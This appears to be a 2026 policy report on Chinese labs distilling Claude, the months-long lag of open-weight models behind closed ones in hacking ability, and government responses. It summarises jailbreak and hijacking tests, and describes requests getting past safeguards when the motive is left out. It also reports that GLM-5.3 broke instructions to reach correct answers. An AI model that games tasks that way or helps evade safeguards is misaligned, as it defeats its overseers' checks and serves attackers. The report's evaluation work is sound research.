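| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Ho uses an estimate of 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, even Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges would come to about 4 billion tokens, as much as DeepSeek used for the student models it published. But the companies did not use every exchange as an answer for a student model to imitate. Zhipu, for example, used many of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

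Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, and had saved exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using its model Kimi. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. A developer can therefore collect training data from ordinary use, which looks less suspicious than thousands of near-identical prompts.

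Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It has published its conclusions and some examples but not the underlying records, so outsiders have little to check. It also supports export controls on chips, and in February it cited the campaigns as an argument for them.

### The replies and the American response

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba, which did not immediately respond to Reuters.

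The Chinese government has said more. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander". In September the Commerce Ministry said that American claims were groundless, that distillation was a common and neutral technique, and that China would retaliate if the United States used it as a pretext against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article by Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times, also reports the ministry's claim that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. That would not excuse fraudulent accounts, but it does weaken any objection to distillation itself.

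The White House made its accusation in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 23 April 2026. He promised to share information with companies, help develop good defensive practice and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. A day earlier the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to list such distillers publicly and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Within hours OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models for its new Kimi K3. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of having done so.

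On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that the firms had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

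Penalties have come more slowly. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) observed in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls did not cover large-scale distillation. That month the administration also held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist because it did not want to escalate tensions with Beijing.

### Does distillation explain the small gap?

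If distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development, it might explain why open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail closed ones by only a few months. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so something must be helping the smaller companies keep up. Ho asks whether distillation saves enough computing to offset the difference in spending.

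The evidence suggests that distillation reduces the computing needed to train a model by a factor of several, though not clearly by ten. On GPQA, DeepSeek's distilled models match models that needed several times more computing for their initial training. On MATH the factor is in the hundreds or more, but this mostly shows that a single benchmark can be misleading. Olmo 3, an American open-weight model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as much training data, but distillation was only one of the methods used to train it, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit. OpenAI's small models are probably several times smaller than the ones they were distilled from, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

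If the computing behind the best models, adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing is one year behind. If distillation makes that developer's computing go three times as far, the gap shrinks to a factor of 3.3, or a little over six months. On these rough assumptions, distillation would remove almost half of the delay, and other factors would have to explain the rest.

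Other explanations are plausible. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less computing, because they could see that the idea worked. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that frontier outputs give a student model a good start but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to these outputs would be a temporary setback, and that independent companies would suffer most. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so a developer can distil without using Claude or GPT.

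ByteDance offers a partial comparison because its founder reportedly banned the distillation of competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Neither Anthropic nor the American agencies have accused it of distillation. Ho guesses that ByteDance's model Doubao Pro used a lot of computing for what it can do, as one would expect if the company did not distill, but one company's unconfirmed policy is weak evidence.

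Miles Brundage has said that he had seen no good analysis of how much distillation narrows the gap. Ho makes a serious attempt, but calls the evidence patchy and offers the conclusion as a weak guess. The accusers' counts measure how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved. It seems that distillation shortens the lag, perhaps by months, and that a government would be unwise to expect a long lag if distillation stopped.

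### What a closed release contains

A closed release keeps the weights private and lets the developer change what users can see. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and can require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity. By October it was reporting that distillers could collect 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If that holds up and other American developers do the same, the next generation of Chinese models will be a better test of how much distillation matters than any so far, although companies can still train on data they collected earlier.

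Safeguards against misuse can also limit copying. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they judged to be less well protected. So one developer's safeguards prevent an ability from being copied only if every other model with that ability is similarly protected.

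Access is hard to police because most illicit buyers are not distillers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a Chinese grey market that serves professors, students and programmers, sometimes at discounts of 70% to 90% on the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. Uren expects this market to adapt to any measure short of a ban that would also shut out legitimate users.

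Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations. Restricting a model to a few known customers removes most of the opportunity to distil it, but doesn't stop rivals from developing the same ability on their own. If a developer gives the public access to a model and later withdraws it, customers can still use the answers they have already bought to train other models.

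## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release and the open-weight models that caught up

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that was unusually good at writing exploits, which are code that uses software flaws to break into systems. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Anthropic considered the model dangerous enough to justify an initiative of more than $100 million.

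OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 mainly to give the field time to discuss what to do. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to give software makers time to repair their worst flaws before attackers had a similar model, so that attackers would later find less to exploit. How much the software makers could repair depended on how soon an open-weight model reached the same level.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding them.

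### What early access achieved

The best-documented results come from Mozilla, which fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) credits both the model and Mozilla's own better methods for steering such models, running them at scale and filtering out false alarms.

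For years, Mozilla's realistic goal was to make attacks on Firefox so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can now win outright. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix.) Winning outright would require the supply of serious flaws to run out, and it is too early to tell whether it will, because Firefox changes every week.

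Anthropic's lead over other closed developers was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. A week later AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. But GPT-5.5 was also closed, so OpenAI kept control of it.

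People outside the programme also reportedly used Mythos Preview without authorisation. Unlike Meta after the LLaMA leak, Anthropic could still shut these users out. But the reports suggest that limiting access to a few approved customers works only if those customers' accounts and computers are secure.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. The same day it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 became the subject of a government order that month.

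### How to compute the lag

To compute an open-weight model's lag, take its score on some test and find the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two releases:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with an equal or higher score

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general measure, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.00, just below Kimi K2.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.45. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind Gemini 3 Pro. The lag would be longer if another closed model had reached 151.60 earlier in the autumn.

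Small errors in the scores can change this result a lot. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a score range of 148.44 to 159.28. If its true score were 150, the first closed model to match it would be GPT-5, and the lag would be more than eight months. If it were 156, that model would be Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, and the lag would be two months. Averages over several models are more reliable than a comparison of any one pair, though they still depend on which tests go into the index.

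The calculation also covers only the past, because it gives the age of the closed models that today's best open-weight model has already matched. To predict when somebody will publish the equivalent of today's best closed model, a government has to assume that the next lag will resemble the last one. If closed models suddenly improve faster, as they did in April, nobody can measure the new lag until an open-weight model catches up.

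### Why the estimates differ

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on its general index. The gap was about 7 points, similar to that between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of four months and 8 points since January. Given how uncertain individual scores are, the one-month increase does not mean much.

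These averages describe the best open-weight models, and others can be much further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The measured lag between open-weight and closed models depends at least as much on the choice of test as on the choice of model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks for all periods, because every benchmark is a product of its time. An old test can also hide a difference once both kinds of model score nearly perfectly. Open-weight models often lag further behind on newer or less common tasks. They were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of whether models understand photographs of furniture assembly.

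Open-weight models also lag further behind closed models on tests with secret questions. In a comparison across 17 benchmarks, they were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. The comparison measured the time from when a closed model first passed a score threshold, usually set every 5 percentage points, to when an open-weight model passed it. The lag is probably shorter on public tests because some developers train on the test questions, or on very similar material, which inflates their models' scores.

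The estimate of 8 to 10 months may be too long. Evaluators often run Chinese open-weight models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured server lowers the score. Benchmarks also tend to cover more closed models than open ones, which makes it more likely that a closed model passed a threshold early by luck. Even so, four months on a general index is probably closer to the low end of the plausible range for practical work.

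### Measuring the lag in hacking ability

For Glasswing, the relevant lag is in hacking ability. AISI published its first estimate of this lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used a different kind of test for each end of the newer range. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest were for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest were for experts with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind.

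The second kind of test used cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The Last Ones, the range that Mythos Preview was first to complete, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this range as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, so it was almost seven months behind. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of a long plan.

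The open-weight models were cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of the four on this range, but an attacker could buy about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

A larger token budget can also change the result. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when it was given 10 million tokens for the tasks it had failed. A fixed budget makes models comparable, but it may understate what a patient attacker could do with any of them. The paper also estimates that GLM-5, an open-weight model, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

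| Estimate | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro only | 93 days |

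*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) is the source of the October figure. It uses an Epoch AI index of cyber abilities, on which the leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In August, GLM-5.3 had looked much closer to the frontier. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Developers choose which results to announce, and a model can do well on one public benchmark while lagging by half a year across many tests.

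### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together. They found it well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2 (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

The first test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 24%, and the top American models an average of 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The difference was larger for the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none.

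On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the range in one of ten attempts. No model had completed it before April, so by this measure Kimi K3 was only about three months behind Mythos Preview. It was further behind in reliability, since the best closed models now succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

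AISI and CAISI turned off the American models' safeguards for these tests. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but a member of the public would have got less help from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an attacker without special access, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and a closed American model was therefore probably smaller than the gap in their scores.

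The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so Claude's answers would give a distilled model few examples of hacking to learn from. This is consistent with Anthropic's account that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable. It is less consistent with Anthropic's claim that a distilled model can acquire dangerous cyber abilities from answers about other subjects.

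Developers can also train the ability directly. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments, then considered the result risky enough to delay publishing the weights for two weeks. During the delay, Z.ai gave access to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had with Glasswing. Two weeks is not long to repair software, but the delay shows a Chinese open-weight developer accepting the reasons for a restricted release.

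### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. The company said it had cut hacking data before publishing the weights (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). On 8 December, AISI reported that the model was the first open-weight model to perform comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

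The new ranges have better security than The Last Ones. Doing Life is a small company network that follows basic official guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and signed network traffic. The model starts inside the network. In Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside with no passwords and only one vulnerable website to attack, and the machines have current updates. Zero Energy is the hardest because its designers did not plant a way in and a security review found none. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the AISI test results given below.

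| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Completed 3 of 10; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed 0 of 10; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | Completed 0 of 12 | Completed 0 of 12 |

"Comparable" is a loose description because there were so few attempts. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%, and two in ten with about 6% to 51%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro could be noticeably better or worse than Mythos 5. On Zero Energy, the only similarity was that neither model got through. AISI did not test other skills, such as developing exploits, where Kimi K3 had been weakest in July.

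The ranges were also easier than a real target. Nobody was defending them, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Both versions of Doing Life contained a planted attack path, and none of the networks used cloud services, which most companies now use.

A successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If the failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 for each success on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. AISI used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it through its API, and the model refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not need a jailbreak or any retraining. For Mythos 5, AISI had turned off the safeguards. Whatever data Moonshot removed, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept enough hacking ability to attack a network with basic protection.

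AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights were published about five months after. But closed models had improved a great deal in the spring, so open-weight models now trailed much stronger models by the same interval.

By then, closed models had advanced again. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, with safeguards off, had broken into Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never done so. AISI expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models during 2027.

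### Models that nobody outside can test

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones usually start from a closed model's public release, but its developer had its capabilities before then. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, gives it to selected defenders in April and starts selling it in June, and somebody publishes an open-weight equivalent in November. An index based on public releases gives a lag of five months, but the company was ten months ahead and the defenders had seven months to prepare.

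For this reason, a commentary by Tech Jack Solutions treats Epoch AI's four-month figure as a minimum. Open-weight developers also finish their models before publishing them, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, for example, came out after the model's release. But closed developers have more reasons to wait, and the longer they hold back their best models, the more the figure understates the gap. A restricted release could make open-weight models seem to catch up even if they were falling further behind.

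Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, so Mythos Preview would plausibly have done about as well on the new ranges. If so, the ability existed outside Anthropic in April, and the lag to Moonshot's weights was about seven months instead of five.

The extra months help only those the developer has told. To estimate how much warning it has, a government would need to know when developers finish their models and what those models can do. It cannot get this information from public benchmarks.

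### Using the lag to prepare

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Helen Toner uses a broader term, "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments should use the time before an ability becomes cheap and common to prepare society for it, because they will probably fail to stop it from spreading in the long run.

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues made a related argument in 2024 about how societies can adapt to advanced AI. In their view, restricting models becomes harder as abilities spread and also blocks useful applications, so governments should reduce the harm an ability does once it is widely available. Some measures make harmful use less likely, some defend against it, and others repair the damage afterwards. For example, a company might defend itself against cyberattacks by fixing its software and limit the damage by keeping backups that an intruder cannot reach.

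Glasswing concentrated on defence, mainly on finding and fixing flaws. Several organisations may have to act before a fix protects anyone. If a software company needs a month to find and repair a flaw and another month to ship the update, and a hospital installs updates every three months, the hospital might not be safe until the end of the fifth month. If open-weight models took seven months to catch up, the hospital would be protected two months before then, but if they took four, it could be exposed for a month. Many organisations are slower than this, and some machines never get updates.

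The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, has raised a different objection, about who counts as a defender. Anthropic made that decision under Glasswing, and European Union authorities at first had no access to Mythos Preview. Starting with large software companies makes sense, because they can protect their customers by fixing widely used products. But nobody with access was likely to repair a hospital's custom-built program, and the hospital could not use Mythos Preview to examine it. Such an organisation could start preparing only when it could get a comparable model or when somebody told it what to expect.

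Open-weight models can help such organisations. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, a critic of publishing models with dangerous abilities, answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Both points seem right. Attackers and defenders get an open-weight model at the same time, so it favours whichever side can act on it faster.

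AISI's ranges give a rough idea of how much preparation can help. Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes broke into a network with basic protection but never into Zero Energy. An organisation that used the summer to reach Zero Energy's standard would probably have been safe from that model acting alone. It would not have been safe from GPT-6 Astra, and an open-weight equivalent of that model may be only months away. Organisations therefore have to prepare again each time a stronger closed model appears.

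In late October, people in the industry began to speak of "Black October" after many critical flaws were announced, including some in the software-hosting system GitLab. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees this as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, though he also thinks that overworked emergency teams may be a sign that the system is working. The number of announced flaws doesn't settle the question, because it rises when either defenders or attackers find more of them.

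### Fixes that help attackers

A published fix can help an attacker. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a change that repairs a flaw and work out what the flaw was. Users' browsers remain vulnerable until they get the new version, a period security specialists call the patch gap. Attackers have long known about this gap, but exploiting it took considerable time and skill.

Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview could turn security fixes into working attacks, both for Firefox and for Windows, whose source code is not public. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers showed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could do the same for Firefox (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). They gave the model only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and it produced working attacks on all six versions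 released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer, including saved passwords.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and building a realistic offline test environment, so a newcomer could not have started by paying only $1,000 per attack. The researchers described the task to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. They spent about as much on similar attempts against Chrome as on the Firefox project, and those attempts failed. They take little comfort from this, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

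To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed a second, undisclosed flaw in addition to a published fix. The researchers reported this flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in its 27 October release. That should make similar attacks harder, at least for a while.

This result complicates the case for Glasswing. Mozilla's hundreds of fixes in April removed flaws that an attacker might have found later, but each published fix could also guide an attacker until users had the update. That risk was limited while only a few organisations had a model that could exploit such fixes. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, anyone with enough money and patience could try to exploit them. jyn's *a year to fix security* makes a similar point about the smaller GLM-5.3-flash, which an individual with some savings can run day and night.

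Software makers can respond without restricting any model. Ament and colleagues advise them to keep security fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship, and to move them from test versions to the public release more quickly. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but even that may be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build.

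## Open-weight models: what governments can do after publication

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI, the American testing body, downloaded them, ran the model on its own servers without needing Z.ai's permission, and finished an assessment 22 days later. Any other government with enough computing power could have done the same. But if CAISI had found something alarming, neither it nor Z.ai could have recalled the model. Once a model is public, governments can still make rules for those who buy, host or adapt it, and they can use what they learn from it to decide how to treat the next one.

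### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers mathematics, science, programming, hacking, resistance to manipulation and safeguards. Because CAISI ran the model itself, Z.ai could not see the questions or serve a different version. To check that its setup was not lowering the model's performance, CAISI reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published. It accessed the American models through APIs, and for the ability tests it used versions with the outer filters turned off, which presumably required the developers' cooperation.

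The table gives the scores on five of the nine ability tests, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on Chrome) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
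| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 nearly kept up on the public science exam but fell far behind on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote. Z.ai had placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but it scored well below Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, on PortBench.

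To put all the models on one scale, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results together. On the scale it publishes, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 200 points stronger solves it 76% of the time, and a model 400 points stronger solves it 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). The method can compare models that took different tests, but it assumes that all the tasks draw on a single ability.

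By this measure, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in general capability and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. AISI had also judged Claude Opus 4.6 the closest match on its own short hacking tasks.

### What the safeguards stopped

CAISI wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve working towards an attack step by step with no stated malicious purpose, so an attacker could apparently get help by leaving out the motive.

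The nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result. GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test (The Next Web). In CAISI's biology test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

Companies that use a model as an agent also worry about hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent will read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American ones. A government that judged Chinese models only by their origin would miss this difference between them.

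### What CAISI learned late, or did not test

Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. CAISI published its findings on 17 July, after people had been downloading the model for a month.

CAISI had the weights, so it could have retrained GLM-5.2 to stop refusing, as a determined attacker would, but it tested the model only with its refusals in place. It therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The results are a fair guide to what a casual user would get from it.

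A test of a published model can also go out of date because people can keep training it. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to later training in its model card for *GLM-5.3*. By Z.ai's measurements, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. So somebody with enough skill and computing power could probably have made the GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested in July much better at hacking.

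Published weights give only a partial view of the developer. They do not directly show which data Z.ai used or whether it trained on Claude's answers. To find out, a government would need the company's records and interviews with its staff, which publication does not provide.

Still, publication lets many people check the same model. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this comparison deserves some suspicion, but anyone with the weights can repeat the GLM tests. By the end of October, the security firm Irregular had also tested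 the model and found that it broke instructions to reach correct answers, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation in October, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

### Rules for buyers

On 20 November 2026 two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party looked most closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

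Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day (Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026)). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one. The usual tools of trade policy are hard to apply when there is no shipment or payment to block. Z.ai has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List for some time, but the list restricts what Americans may export to a company, so they can still download its models.

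*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, test such models systematically, and build up an American open-weight alternative. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The list may matter more than the ban, since a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product, and a contractor who doesn't know the model is there can't comply with the ban.

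Parts of this programme are older. The leaders of the House China committee proposed a ban for federal agencies in June 2025 (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill from this September that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

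The chairmen compare the situation with Huawei, whose network equipment became so common in rural America that Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison works better for cost than for danger. A model on an American company's servers does not depend on its developer for maintenance, and a customer can usually replace it with another in months. However, a renamed model is harder for an inspector to trace than a radio on a tower, and it could contain behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

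The chairmen also argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind, at least in hacking. They cite an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 built attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Lee and Barry's broader index still put the lag at six to seven months in October, so the claim holds for some hacking skills but not for hacking as a whole.

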